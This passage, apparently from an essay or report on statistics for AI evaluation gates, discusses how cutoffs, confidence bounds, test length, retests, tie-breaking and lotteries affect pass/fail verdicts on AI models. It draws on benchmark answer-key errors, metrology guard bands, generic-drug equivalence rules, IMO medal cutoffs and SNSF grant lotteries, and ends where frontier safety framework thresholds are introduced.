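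Comparing scores from different harnesses can mislead. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how press coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still a very large improvement.

A quality bar should use the harness that customers will get, but a danger threshold should use the strongest harness that a misuser could plausibly build, because a weak one can make a dangerous system look safe.

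### A corrected answer key

On 12 June 2026, Epoch released a new version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Of the original 350 problems, Epoch corrected 135 and removed 12. It had earlier estimated from a random sample that only about 1 in 20 problems had errors.

| GPT-5.5 | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
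| Tiers 1–3 | 51.7% | 85.3% |
| Tier 4 | 35.4% | 72.5% |

The old scores are from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* and the new ones are from *GPT‑5.6* (2026), its announcement of the next model. OpenAI may have changed other settings in between, but the errors alone could explain nearly all of the rise on Tiers 1–3. Epoch changed or removed 128 of those 300 problems, about 43%. If the old version had marked every right answer to a faulty problem as wrong, a model with a true score of 85.3% would have scored about 49%. On Tier 4 the same calculation gives 45%, about 10 points above the old score, but Tier 4 has only 48 problems, so some of that gap could be chance.

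Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose for all models on the new version, while model rankings stayed similar. A rank cutoff would therefore have passed and failed mostly the same models on both versions. A score cutoff of 80% on Tiers 1–3 would have failed GPT-5.5 on the old version and passed it on the new one. If 80% had been a danger threshold, GPT-5.5 would have been cleared without safeguards based on its old score.

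Far fewer errors can cause wrong verdicts near a cutoff. Suppose 5% of the answers in the key to the 500-question test are wrong, so that right answers to those questions never count. A system with a true ability of 82% will then score 77.9% on average, and its chance of passing will drop from 89% to 14%. On a 2,000-question test with the same share of errors, that chance would be about 1%. The longer test would give the wrong verdict more often, even though standard errors, including Epoch AI's usual ones, would be smaller.

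### Fixing the cutoff and the test together

A cutoff of 80% is therefore incomplete without the test it applies to. A usable rule might require an average of at least 400 right answers over three runs of version 1.2 of the test, in a named harness, at high reasoning effort, and with a stated limit on the length of the model's work. It should also cover failed requests and runs in which the model cheats. These conditions have to be set before anyone sees the results, since otherwise a developer can choose the ones that give the verdict it wants.

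The details do change. In November 2025 Epoch gave models ten times as many tokens, the units of text they read and write, because they kept hitting the old limit. It raised the version number and retested a selection of recent strong models. In January 2026 it found faults in the grader for one Tier 4 problem and in the statement of another, and changed the scores and the version number again. OpenAI cautions in the safety report on its next model, *GPT-5.6*, that results from outside the report's own table are generally not directly comparable, because graders and datasets change over time.

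When a test changes, the gate's owner can run the same systems on both versions and see how far their scores move. How to update the cutoff depends on how it was set. If judges used the Angoff method, they need to rate the corrected questions again. If the cutoff is a human baseline, people need to play the new version, or at least the parts that differ. If it was based on harm, the owner needs a new estimate of the risk at each score.

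Raising the cutoff until the same systems pass as before would keep the old verdicts, including the wrong ones. If a company required 80% on FrontierMath because it wanted a model that could solve four in five of the problems, then GPT-5.5's old fail was a false fail, and the cutoff should stay at 80%.

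## Requiring a confidence bound to clear the cutoff

Luck can decide a close result even when the cutoff and the test are both fixed. C's 405 right answers put it above the 80% cutoff, but a system with a true ability of 79% would get 405 or more on about 15% of tests. The gate's owner can handle such cases by deciding what a system has to prove. If it must prove that it meets a quality bar, the lower confidence bound of its score has to reach the cutoff. If it must prove that it is below a danger threshold, the upper bound has to stay below the cutoff. Under both rules, a system fails if its result is too uncertain to show that it should pass.

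A gate that uses only the score puts the burden of proof on neither side. The owner could instead give applicants the benefit of the doubt by failing only those the evidence shows to be below the cutoff.

### One-sided bounds for the six systems

Each of these rules uses only one end of an interval. A one-sided 95% bound lies 1.645 standard errors from the score, rather than the 1.96 of the usual two-sided interval, because the whole 5% risk is on one side. For a system with a true ability of exactly 80%, the standard error on the 500-question test is about 8.9 right answers, which gives a margin of 14.7. A system therefore needs about 415 right answers to show that it meets an 80% bar, and about 385 or fewer to show that it is below an 80% danger threshold. Calculating the standard error from each system's own score moves these limits by about one question.

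| System | Right answers | Lower bound | Upper bound | Top three | At least 80% | What the bounds show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 430 | 83.4% | 88.6% | pass | pass | above 80% |
| B | 417 | 80.7% | 86.1% | pass | pass | above 80% |
| C | 405 | 78.1% | 83.9% | pass | pass | undecided |
| D | 404 | 77.9% | 83.7% | fail | pass | undecided |
| E | 403 | 77.7% | 83.5% | fail | pass | undecided |
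| F | 370 | 70.8% | 77.2% | fail | fail | below 80% |

The top-three gate passes C but fails D, and the 80% gate passes C, D and E. A gate on the lower confidence bound fails all three and passes only A and B. If 80% is a danger threshold, only F avoids the safeguards, as it did under the score-only gate. A system with 390 right answers would also have avoided them under the score-only gate, but it would need them once the confidence bound has to clear the cutoff.

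The next table shows how the burden of proof changes a system's chance of meeting an 80% quality bar on a 500-question test.

| True ability | System must prove it meets the bar (415) | Score alone decides (400) | Owner must prove it falls short (386) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | under 1% | under 1% | 14% |
| 79% | 2% | 31% | 85% |
| 80% | 5% | 52% | 95% |
| 81% | 14% | 73% | 99% |
| 83% | 52% | 97% | over 99% |
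| 85% | 91% | over 99% | over 99% |

Requiring the confidence bound to clear the cutoff reduces the chance of a false pass from 31% to 2% for a system with a true score of 79%, but a system at 81%, which deserves to pass, now fails 86% of the time. With a 95% bound, the 5% risk of a false pass applies to a system exactly at the cutoff. The share of passing systems whose true score is below the cutoff can differ from 5%, because it also depends on how many weak systems take the test.

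### How many questions a proof takes

With 500 questions, scores within about 3 points of the cutoff on either side are undecided. Halving that margin takes four times as many questions, so even with 2,000 questions, scores within about 1.5 points would be undecided.

To find how long a test has to be for a good system to pass, let $p_0$ be the cutoff and $p_1$ the system's true ability. For an 80% chance of passing, the number of questions is about

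$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1 - p_0}\right)^2$$

The first term in the numerator covers the distance from the cutoff to the score needed to pass. The second adds the margin the system needs to reach that score on four tests out of five. The table assumes that each system's measured score is its true ability.

| System | True ability | Questions for an 80% chance of passing |
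|---|---|---|
| A | 86.0% | 250 |
| B | 83.4% | 820 |
| C | 81.0% | 9,800 |
| D | 80.8% | 15,300 |
| E | 80.6% | 27,300 |

B passed the 500-question test with two right answers to spare, but it would pass only about 62% of fresh tests of that length. C needs nearly 10,000 questions to get its confidence bound over the cutoff, and about 17,000 to raise the chance of that to 95%. For most purposes, confirming that a system is one point above the bar isn't worth that much testing.

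Miller recommends at least 1,000 questions for a new test, based on an example in which two models differ by 3 points. The formula above gives a similar figure, about 1,050, for one system that is 3 points above an 80% bar. Asking each question several times can reduce the number of questions needed. In another of Miller's examples, where the chance of a correct answer varies evenly across questions from 0 to 100%, two answers per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half. Repetition could remove at most two-thirds of the variance in that example, because the choice of questions still adds variation. If the same limit applied to C, it would need about 3,300 questions even with unlimited repeats.

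Related questions widen the bounds instead. On DROP, they roughly triple the standard error, so the benchmark would need about nine times as many questions to give bounds as narrow as the simple formula suggests.

### Showing that a harm is rare

Some danger thresholds limit how often a model does something harmful, and the limit may be far below 1%. If testers try $n$ independent prompts and see no harmful answers, the upper 95% bound on the harm rate $p$ is the value that solves

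$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that showing the failure rate is below 1% takes 299 clean results. By the same formula, a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 and a limit of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000. AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, is therefore large enough for only the first limit.

Kaur argues that better tests can help more than longer ones. Suppose a team of skilled attackers can get harmful answers from 90% of dangerous models but only 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails to break a model this way, the odds that the model is dangerous fall to a ninth of what they were, and a second, independent failure lowers them to 1/81 of the original odds. But if the team can also break 85% of acceptable models, one failure reduces the odds by only a third. Judging the test therefore requires the team's success rate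 against acceptable models as well as dangerous ones.

These rates are illustrative, and real ones would be hard to get because there is no large collection of models known to be dangerous. Still, the argument matters for very rare harms, where a proof by random prompts may need too many prompts for anyone to attempt.

### Guard bands in measurement

Engineers and inspectors have long had to decide from imperfect measurements whether a product meets its specification. The standard guide is JCGM 106, which the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) republished as *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012). It describes three rules.

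Under *simple acceptance*, also called shared risk, a product passes if its measured value is within the permitted limits. The buyer and seller share the consequences of mistakes, and the chance of a wrong verdict can be up to 50% when the measurement is close to a limit.

Under *guarded acceptance*, the measured value must be inside the limit by a set distance, called the guard band. The guard band is commonly two standard errors, which keeps the chance that an accepted product is out of specification to at most 2.3%. The 15 questions between 400 and 415 are a guard band of this kind.

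*Guarded rejection* puts the guard band outside the limit, so that a product fails only on clear evidence. The guide's example is a speed limit of 100 km/h enforced with a radar that has a standard error of 2%. Police who want to be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding should issue tickets only for readings of about 107 km/h or more. The burden of proof is on the police because a ticket may lead to a court case.

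OIML also gives an example in which inspectors using a guard band reject good items. A factory makes electrical resistors, 10% of which are outside their specification. Inspectors measure them all and use a guard band of half a standard error. Out of 100 resistors, they accept 84, only one of which is bad, so the share of bad resistors shipped falls from 10% to about 1%. But seven of the 16 they reject are good.

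### Generic drugs

Drug regulators, including those in the United States and the European Union, apply a similar rule to generic medicines. The maker must show that its product delivers nearly the same amount of the active ingredient to the bloodstream as the original. In a typical study, volunteers take both products at different times, and researchers compare the total amount absorbed and the peak concentration. For each measure, the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the generic's average to the original's must lie entirely within 80% to 125%.

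The limits are symmetrical for ratios, because if one product delivers 80% as much as another, the second delivers 125% as much as the first. A 90% interval leaves a 5% risk at each end, so the rule amounts to two one-sided tests, one showing that the generic doesn't deliver too little and the other that it doesn't deliver too much.

A generic with an estimated ratio of 92% and an interval of 85% to 100% passes. One with an estimated ratio of exactly 100% fails if its interval runs from 78% to 128%, even though its estimate is better. Because the whole interval has to fall between 80% and 125%, a generic whose estimate differs from the original by 20% won't pass in practice. If the interval extends about 15% to each side, the estimate has to be between 92% and 109%.

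The rule puts the burden of proof on the maker because patients can't easily check whether a generic works as well as the original. If regulators required only that a study find no significant difference, a maker could pass by testing very few volunteers, since small studies seldom find one.

The same mistake can make an AI system look safe. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss experiments that measure how much better people do at a harmful task, or a safe stand-in for one, with a model's help. Here, missing a real danger is worse than a false alarm, so they recommend enough participants for a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern. If the result isn't significant, they want researchers to use two one-sided tests, as in drug trials, before claiming the model is safe.

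### Choosing the burden from the costs

The usual 5% risk is a convention, and a gate's owner can replace it with one based on the costs of mistakes. Let $r$ be the chance, given the test result, that a pass would be false. Passing the system is the cheaper choice when

$$r \times \text{cost of a false pass} < (1-r) \times \text{cost of a false fail}$$

which means that $r$ must be below

$$\frac{\text{cost of a false fail}}{\text{cost of a false fail} + \text{cost of a false pass}}$$

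The table shows the resulting limits on the 500-question test, assuming that before the test the system was equally likely to have any true ability near the cutoff.

| Cost of a false pass, compared with a false fail | Highest acceptable $r$ | Needed to meet an 80% bar | Most allowed below an 80% danger threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 400 | 399 |
| 4 times | 20% | 408 | 392 |
| 19 times | 5% | 415 | 385 |
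| 99 times | 1% | 421 | 379 |

Comparing the score with the cutoff is therefore right when a false pass and a false fail are equally bad, and requiring the 95% bound to clear it is right when a false pass is 19 times as bad. C should pass the quality bar only if a false pass is less than about two and a half times as bad as a false fail. That may well be true for a tax assistant whose answers an accountant checks. For a system that could help someone build a weapon, a false pass could be thousands of times as bad as unnecessary safeguards.

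The size of the guard band also depends on what the owner knows about the field. In another example from OIML, a factory makes ball bearings that may wobble by at most 2 micrometres, and 4.2% of them exceed that limit. The factory wants no more than 0.1% of its output to be bad bearings that pass inspection. A guard band of only about 1.3 standard errors achieves this, because most bearings are well within the limit. Even so, about 7.5% of its output would be good bearings that fail.

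The calculation treats all false passes as equally harmful, but passing a system at 79.9% does much less harm than passing one at 70%. A fuller rule would multiply the harm from each possible shortfall by its probability. The calculation also needs an estimate of how harmful false passes are relative to false fails, which people may dispute. But a 95% bound already implies a ratio of 19 to 1 under the table's assumptions, so using one doesn't avoid that judgment.

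### The jump moves

With a gate on a confidence bound, one lucky guess can still change a verdict, as it could with the 80% gate. For the quality bar, the line between failing and passing is now between 414 and 415 right answers.

Requiring the confidence bound to clear the cutoff still leaves a jump between fail and pass, but it puts the jump in a better place. When only the score has to clear the cutoff, the systems closest to the jump are about as likely to be below the bar as above it. When the bound has to clear it, a system that barely passes is probably good enough. One that barely misses hasn't been shown to be good enough, but more testing could still settle the question, so the result needn't be a final fail.

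### Short tests and the wrong bound

A shorter test makes a quality bar harder to clear and a danger threshold easier to trip.

| Questions | Needed to meet an 80% bar | Most allowed below an 80% danger threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 87 (87%) | 73 (73%) |
| 500 | 415 (83%) | 385 (77%) |
| 2,000 | 1,630 (81.5%) | 1,570 (78.5%) |

F, with a true ability of 74%, would avoid the safeguards on about 94% of 500-question tests but only about 45% of 100-question tests. This is unfair to F if someone else chose the short test. But if the developer chooses and pays for the test, the rule gives the developer a good reason to pay for a longer one.

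The incentive reverses if the gate uses the wrong bound. Suppose a company adds safeguards only when the *lower* bound reaches the danger threshold, so someone has to prove the system dangerous. On 100 questions, a system could then score 86% and avoid the safeguards. A scored 86% on the long test. It would avoid the safeguards on more than half of 100-question tests but on only about 2% of 500-question tests, so its developer would do best to test it as little as possible.

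One protection is to set a minimum test length as well as choosing the right bound. In legal metrology, inspectors sometimes use simple acceptance but require twice the standard error to be no more than a third of the largest permitted error. Limiting the standard error to 1 percentage point near an 80% cutoff would require at least 1,600 questions.

### What an error bar covers

A confidence bound accounts only for the kinds of error included in its calculation. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguish a system's accuracy on the questions in a test from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. If C gave the same answers every time, its accuracy on these 500 questions would be 81% with no error, which clears the 80% cutoff. But the lower bound on its accuracy for similar questions would still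 be 78.1%, which is below the cutoff.

Most gates are about the wider population. NIST's *New Report* explains that some models may differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second. It also recommends a statistical model that estimates question difficulty along with system ability. In data from 22 language models, this method gave narrower intervals for the wider population, but it needs more assumptions. Anyone who uses it for a danger threshold should check those assumptions carefully, because an interval that is too narrow can produce a false pass.

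Neither kind of interval covers systematic errors, such as a faulty answer key or a harness that understates a model's ability. JCGM 106 assumes that the measurer has already corrected for known systematic errors. If some may remain, the owner can widen the band. For example, if a weak harness might lower scores by up to 3 points, or 15 questions, the limit for staying below the danger threshold would fall from 385 to 370, which F only just meets. Adding more questions to the test would not reduce this extra width.

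AI developers also allow for the chance that a model will improve after it is tested. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), current practice is to set "safety buffers" before a capability threshold, measured in months or in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods. A model passes if its results suggest that it is at least that far from the threshold. The buffer allows for progress between tests, so it would have to be larger to also cover error in the test, as a guard band does.

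### Recent guidance for AI evaluations

Official guidance on measuring such errors is fairly new. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced draft voluntary practices for testing language models, with a section on analysing and reporting results. In July, an international network whose members include the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union published NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It tells outside evaluators to consider a test's statistical power when choosing it, and to balance the number of questions and repeats against their budget.

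The calculations needn't be a burden. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, has a built-in function that calculates the standard error, and Miller confirms that it uses the right formula for independent questions. Miller also suggests printing the standard error below each score and reporting the number of questions and, if they are related, the number of groups. A reader can use those figures to work out the one-sided bound for any cutoff.

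NAAIMES does not cover how to interpret results, so following it won't determine whether a system with C's score should pass. The gate's owner has to specify this in the rule before the test, by naming the bound, the confidence level and the population of questions.

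## Handling results that are too close to call

Even a carefully written gate will produce some results that are too close to call. In the six-system example, C, D and E score too close to the 80% cutoff for the test to show which side they are on, and too close to one another for it to show which deserves third place. The gate's owner needs a rule for such cases before the scores come in, because afterwards everyone knows who would gain from each choice.

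### Taking the tied group whole

The simplest rule is to treat everyone with the same score alike. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students, follows this rule. Contestants attempt six problems, each scored in whole points from 0 to 7, so more than 600 people share 43 possible totals and large ties are inevitable.

The International Mathematical Olympiad's *Regulations* allow medals for at most half the contestants, unless two-thirds of the Jury, which consists of the national team leaders and a chair, approve more. Gold, silver and bronze medals must be roughly in the ratio 1:2:3, so about one contestant in twelve wins gold. The Jury ranks contestants by total score and chooses a cutoff score for each medal. Contestants with the same total always fall on the same side of a cutoff. The table shows the Jury's recent choices at the bronze cutoff, calculated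 from figures in Myers (2026), *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices*.

| Year | Half the contestants | Size of tied group | Medals without the group | Medals with it | Jury's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 304.5 | 44 | 282 | 326 | 326 |
| 2025 | 315 | 19 | 302 | 321 | 321 |
| 2026 | 333 | 36 | 313 | 349 | 349 |

Admitting the group is easy to defend to the contestants, since nobody misses a medal that someone with the same total won. But the number of passes can then no longer be fixed in advance. That hardly matters for medals, but it would matter to a company that can run only three systems. Excluding the group stays within the limit but may leave places empty.

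On a finer scale there may be no tied group to admit, since even C, D and E have different scores. The owner could count scores within 3 percentage points of each other as tied, but then A would tie with B, and B with E, although A leads E by 5.4 points. It is better to treat all scores within a set distance of the cutoff the same way, though some scores may still fall just inside or just outside that range.

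### AI systems at the medal boundaries

In 2024 two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together scored 28 points on the IMO problems. Gold started at 29, which 58 of the 609 contestants reached, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). The systems got full marks on four problems and no marks on the other two, so one point of partial credit would have raised the result from silver to gold. The comparison with students was loose anyway, because some problems took the systems up to three days, while students get two sessions of four and a half hours.

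A year later, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35, exactly the gold cutoff, as the Romanian newspaper Jurnalul notes in *Premieră mondială* (2026). Luong and Lockhart report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (2025) that Google's model worked within the students' time limit and that IMO coordinators graded its answers but did not check the system itself.

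That year 72 students won gold, many more than the 53 or 54 that the ratio would give. By Myers's calculations, 72 was still the closest number that any cutoff could produce, so at least 37 of those students must have scored exactly 35 points. If the Jury had excluded that group, the same answers would have earned both AIs silver.

The boundaries no longer mattered in 2026, when Huawei and Xiaohongshu, the company behind the app RedNote, each announced a perfect 42. Only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved that score, according to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026). Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, credits Xiaohongshu with the first perfect score by an AI model. An investor reported perfect scores for four more systems, but Jurnalul points out that AI agents graded those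 answers, whereas the IMO graded the two Chinese entries. Only a harder test can separate systems that all score 42, as with the teams that had perfect scores in Kaggle's cactus contest.

### Breaking ties with a second criterion

At the 2015 IMO, someone suggested splitting tied contestants by the sum of the squares of their marks on each problem. Four complete solutions and two blanks give 28 points and a sum of 196. Marks of 5, 5, 5, 5, 4 and 4 also give 28 points, but a sum of 132, so the rule favours complete solutions over scattered partial credit. It can't separate contestants who have the same set of marks, as Myers notes, so everyone who reached 35 with five complete solutions would still be tied.

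A second criterion is useful when it measures something the gate is meant to protect. If C, D and E are candidates for answering tax questions, the owner could prefer the one with the fewest mistakes that would cost customers money. But that count has measurement error too, and having one fewer costly mistake may be as unreliable a lead as having one more right answer. If costly mistakes matter a lot, they belong in the main score. Tie-breakers such as the date of entry always produce a winner, but they don't measure quality, and they reward whoever learns the rule first.

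### Retesting

A retest seems fair to a system that has just missed the bar. The trouble starts when the best result counts. If a system passes one test with probability $q$, its chance of passing at least one of $k$ independent tests is

$$1-(1-q)^k$$

A system with a true ability of 79% passes an 80% bar on about 31% of 500-question tests. If it can retake the test, its chance of passing at least once rises to about 67% with three tries and about 98% with ten. The table compares retaking the test with averaging the scores from three tests that use fresh questions.

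| True ability | One test | Best of three | Average of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 15% | 39% | 3% |
| 79% | 31% | 67% | 18% |
| 80% | 52% | 89% | 51% |
| 81% | 73% | 98% | 85% |

Taking the best of three runs makes both good and bad systems more likely to pass. Averaging the runs makes a system just above the cutoff, at 81%, more likely to pass and one just below it, at 79%, less likely, as a better test should. The rule must therefore state in advance how many runs there will be and that all of them count, including those with low scores.

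Retesting only the near misses, even once, makes the cutoff easier to pass. Suppose any system that fails by ten questions or fewer gets a second test, and the new score replaces the old. The system at 79% then passes about 44% of the time instead of 31%. Systems that pass by ten questions or fewer are just as likely to owe their result to luck, but nobody retests them. The remedy is to retest close results on both sides of the cutoff and pool all the answers.

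At a danger threshold, the developer benefits from the lowest score instead. If the lowest of three scores counted, a system with a true ability of 81% would avoid the safeguards about 60% of the time, rather than 27%.

Pooling needs a further correction when the gate uses a confidence bound. Suppose a system passes outright with 415 right answers out of 500, and one in the undecided strip gets 1,000 more questions and a second chance to clear the bound. A system exactly at the bar then has two chances to pass by luck, which raises its risk of a false pass from 5% to between 8% and 9%. Allowing a 2.5% risk at each stage keeps the total below 5%.

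### Averaging more results

Planned averaging has none of these problems, and where runs are easy to repeat it should come before any of the other remedies. Its weakness is the number of runs it can require. In grant review, each extra run is another reviewer. *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (Heyard, Ott and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that detecting small differences reliably would take 100 or more reviewers per proposal, which is more qualified people than most funders could find.

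Averaging also can't separate equals, so the rule needs a limit on testing and a way to decide once testing reaches it.

### Asking people to decide

Human judgement helps when people can see something the score left out. An engineer who reads C's wrong answers may find that six were network failures, which is a good reason to rerun those questions. Judgement helps much less when a panel only reconsiders the evidence behind the score.

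Panel decisions in grant review can be unreliable. Heyard and colleagues describe a study in which two expert panels judged the same Finnish proposals. Agreement between the panels' final scores was 0.23 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Averaging the outside reviewers' scores without panel discussion gave the same figure. Long discussions of borderline proposals also leave more room for bias.

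The IMO Jury also uses judgement, and its decisions are hard to predict. The rule "get as close to half as possible" fails to match the Jury's bronze cutoff in nine of the 41 contests from 1986 to 2026. Myers would prefer a fixed formula, perhaps with a way for a large majority to overrule it. Since 2015 the Jury has at least voted on the numbers of medals without seeing the corresponding scores. This makes it harder for team leaders to vote in their own students' favour, and other panels could easily do the same.

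### Drawing lots for research grants

Research funders have done the most to acknowledge that some results are too close to call. The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF) tried drawing lots in a fellowship scheme from 2018 to 2020 and extended the option to all its schemes in 2021. Heyard and colleagues, several of whom worked for the foundation, developed a method for deciding which proposals enter the draw.

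It starts with a statistical model that estimates each proposal's true quality $\theta_i$ from the panel's scores, allowing for strict and lenient judges. The expected rank of proposal $i$ is then

$$ER_i = 1 + \sum_{k \neq i} P(\theta_i \le \theta_k)$$

A proposal's expected rank is 1 plus the sum of the chances that each rival is at least as good. A clearly better rival adds almost a full place, and an equal one adds half a place. If the budget covers ten proposals, the provisional funding line is the expected rank of the tenth-ranked proposal. Each proposal also has a 50% credible interval, a range that has a 50% chance of containing its true rank, according to the model. Proposals whose interval includes the line enter the draw, unless there is enough money for all of them.

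A simplified version of the calculation, which assumes independent errors and does not correct for judges, gives these results for the six AI systems and three places.

| System | Right answers | Expected rank | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 430 | 1.17 | pass |
| B | 417 | 2.30 | pass |
| C | 405 | 3.73 | draw |
| D | 404 | 3.85 | draw |
| E | 403 | 3.97 | draw |
| F | 370 | 5.98 | fail |

C, D and E would draw lots for the third place. Ordinary ranks put a full place between each one and the next, while their expected ranks differ by only 0.12.

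Heyard and colleagues applied the full method to five fellowship panels from February 2020. In three, the gap at the funding line was clear enough that no lots were needed. The medicine panel had money for seven of 14 proposals, so the method funded five, rejected five and left four to draw lots for the last two places. The science and engineering panel also had four proposals drawing lots for two places.

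The 50% interval was a political choice to keep these groups small. It leaves out some proposals that are still in doubt. A proposal that just misses the draw can have nearly a one-in-four chance of belonging above the line. A 95% interval would include more of these proposals, but it would leave much more of the budget to chance.

The ranking method improves accuracy modestly. In simulations with 50 proposals and ten judges, the average squared error in the ranks fell from 4.31 with simple averages to 3.72 with the basic version of the model. This reduces the typical error from 2.1 places to 1.9, so better statistics alone would not have removed the need for a draw.

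SNSF's *Drawing lots as a tie-breaker* describes a deliberately low-tech draw, in which staff put numbered slips into opaque capsules, draw them from a clear bowl and film the process. The foundation tells applicants by letter when lots decided the result. In the first round of project funding to use lots, in March 2021, the draw affected nine of 278 proposals. The foundation has since decided 4.5% of its project applications by lot, according to Horizons' *An almost fair system under stress*.

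### Objections to lotteries

One complaint about drawing lots is that it is unjust and could end someone's career. Matthias Egger, then president of the foundation's research council, replied that the draw covers only proposals of equal scientific quality, and that a blind choice between them rules out bias. This is persuasive if the proposals are indistinguishable. Even without a lottery, the outcome depends partly on which reviewers happen to read a proposal, but applicants can't see that element of chance.

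Critics also fear that lotteries will lower the quality of funded work and damage public trust in science, according to the encyclopedia article *Funding by lottery*. The effect on quality depends on how wide the draw is. A lottery among all six would be a poor way to choose, but choosing at random between C, D and E instead of taking C lowers the expected score by at most 0.2 points. Adding F to that draw would raise the loss to about 1.9 points.

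Heyard and colleagues cite a New Zealand survey in which most applicants to a scheme with random selection accepted its use. Some Swiss panel members worried that scores were bunching at the top of the scale and would send too many proposals into the draw. CultureBase's *Evaluation of the Unified Evaluation Procedure and standardised CV format* (2024) examined 3,137 proposals and found these concerns largely unfounded.

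Other funders rely more on chance. An Austrian programme for unconventional ideas picks twelve projects by review and twelve more by lottery from the remaining good ones. Times Higher Education's *Adding lottery to funding process ‘improves women’s success rates’* (2025) reports that women's chance of success rose by almost a quarter at a German foundation that put a lottery before peer review. A lottery at that stage saves work for applicants and reviewers, but it isn't a tie-breaker because no one yet knows which proposals are close.

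A lottery makes most sense when places are limited and the people competing for them have a claim to equal treatment. A company choosing a third AI system for its own use has no duty to treat C, D and E equally, so it may as well take C. A lottery makes no sense at a danger threshold, because there is no fixed number of places and safeguards can be applied to every doubtful system.

### What a narrow miss costs

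Narrowly winning or missing a grant can shape a career. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, studied the Veni grant, worth €250,000, which the Dutch research council gives to recent PhDs. Every winner has a higher evaluation score than every non-winner, so the researchers could use a regression discontinuity design, comparing applicants ranked one or two places above the cutoff with those one or two places below it. The two groups should be almost equally able, so if the grant made no difference, their later careers should look alike.

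| Later outcome | Just below the line | Just above the line |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for the mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won the mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Full professor in 2018 | 19% | 28% |

After eight years the narrow winners had also received about €180,000 more in later grants than the narrow losers, not counting the Veni grant. No other pair of neighbouring groups differed significantly in its chance of a mid-career grant, which suggests that the cutoff, rather than a general trend in ability, caused the gap. The winners' publications and citations didn't jump at the cutoff, so better research doesn't seem to explain their later success.

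Some losers stopped applying, which explains part of the difference. Among applicants for the mid-career grant, about 25% of the narrow losers won it, compared with 44% of the narrow winners. The difference in applications accounts for roughly 5 to 8 of the 16 percentage points between the groups, depending on which of these success rates is used. The rest may come from the prestige of the first grant, or from the time and money it provided for writing a better proposal.

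Related studies had similar results. In *Up or out?*, Gerritsen, Plug and van der Wiel used the same kind of comparison on Dutch grants and found that winning one raised the chance of a successful career in science. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* found a similar effect on later research income in the United Kingdom, though women who won grants also gained in citations and influence. The Dutch applicants who narrowly lost were clearly worse off in funding, although a setback might help some people by teaching them something or making them try harder.

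Bol and colleagues suggest telling unsuccessful applicants how close they came, so that good researchers don't give up. The Swiss letters that mention the draw already do this in part. Any pass-or-fail process with near misses could give this feedback at almost no expense.

### Grading the consequence

Another approach is to make less depend on the cutoff. Bol and colleagues ask whether funders could give smaller grants to more scientists, especially in fields with low equipment costs. A lottery has a similar effect because it makes the chance of a grant fall in steps, from certainty to a half and then to zero in the Swiss medicine panel. Gold, silver and bronze medals also make the prize fall in steps.

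Suppose a prize fund pays nothing for 375 or fewer right answers, the full amount for 425 or more, and a proportional share in between. A gets 100%, B 84%, C 60%, D 58%, E 56% and F nothing. Between those scores, each right answer is worth 2% of the prize, so nobody has much reason to dispute a single question or demand a retest.

Measurement error still affects graded payments. The standard error of about nine questions shifts a payment in the middle of the range by about 18% of the full prize, so most payments will be somewhat wrong, whereas a pass-or-fail rule gets most verdicts exactly right and a few completely wrong. A system with a true ability of 81% would usually be paid modestly too much or too little under graded payments, but would have a 27% chance of losing the whole prize under a pass-or-fail rule.

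Safeguards can often be graded too. An owner might require extra monitoring from a score of 75%, restrict who can use the system from 78% and require the full set of safeguards from 80%. Each step is a cutoff with its own near-ties, but a system that scores just below 80% still has most of the protection. The steps have to start low enough that a dangerous system still gets some safeguards if it scores low by chance. The full set must still apply wherever partial safeguards would not prevent the harm.

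## Reading the capability thresholds in AI safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework is an AI company's published policy for deciding when a new model is dangerous enough to need extra safeguards. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which the policy requires them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks that twelve companies published after an AI summit in Seoul in 2024.

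A test result usually becomes a verdict in five steps.

1. The company describes a dangerous ability in words, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon.
2. It chooses tests that stand in for that ability and may give each one a cutoff.
3. It runs the tests and publishes the results in a system card, the safety report that comes with a new model.
4. Senior staff weigh the results and decide whether the model has the ability.
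5. If it does, the safeguards apply.

The cutoffs apply to test results, but the verdict is about whether a model has the ability that the threshold describes in words. A model can therefore exceed a cutoff without reaching the threshold, or reach the threshold without exceeding any cutoff. OpenAI calls its cutoffs "indicative thresholds" for this reason.

### What the frameworks say

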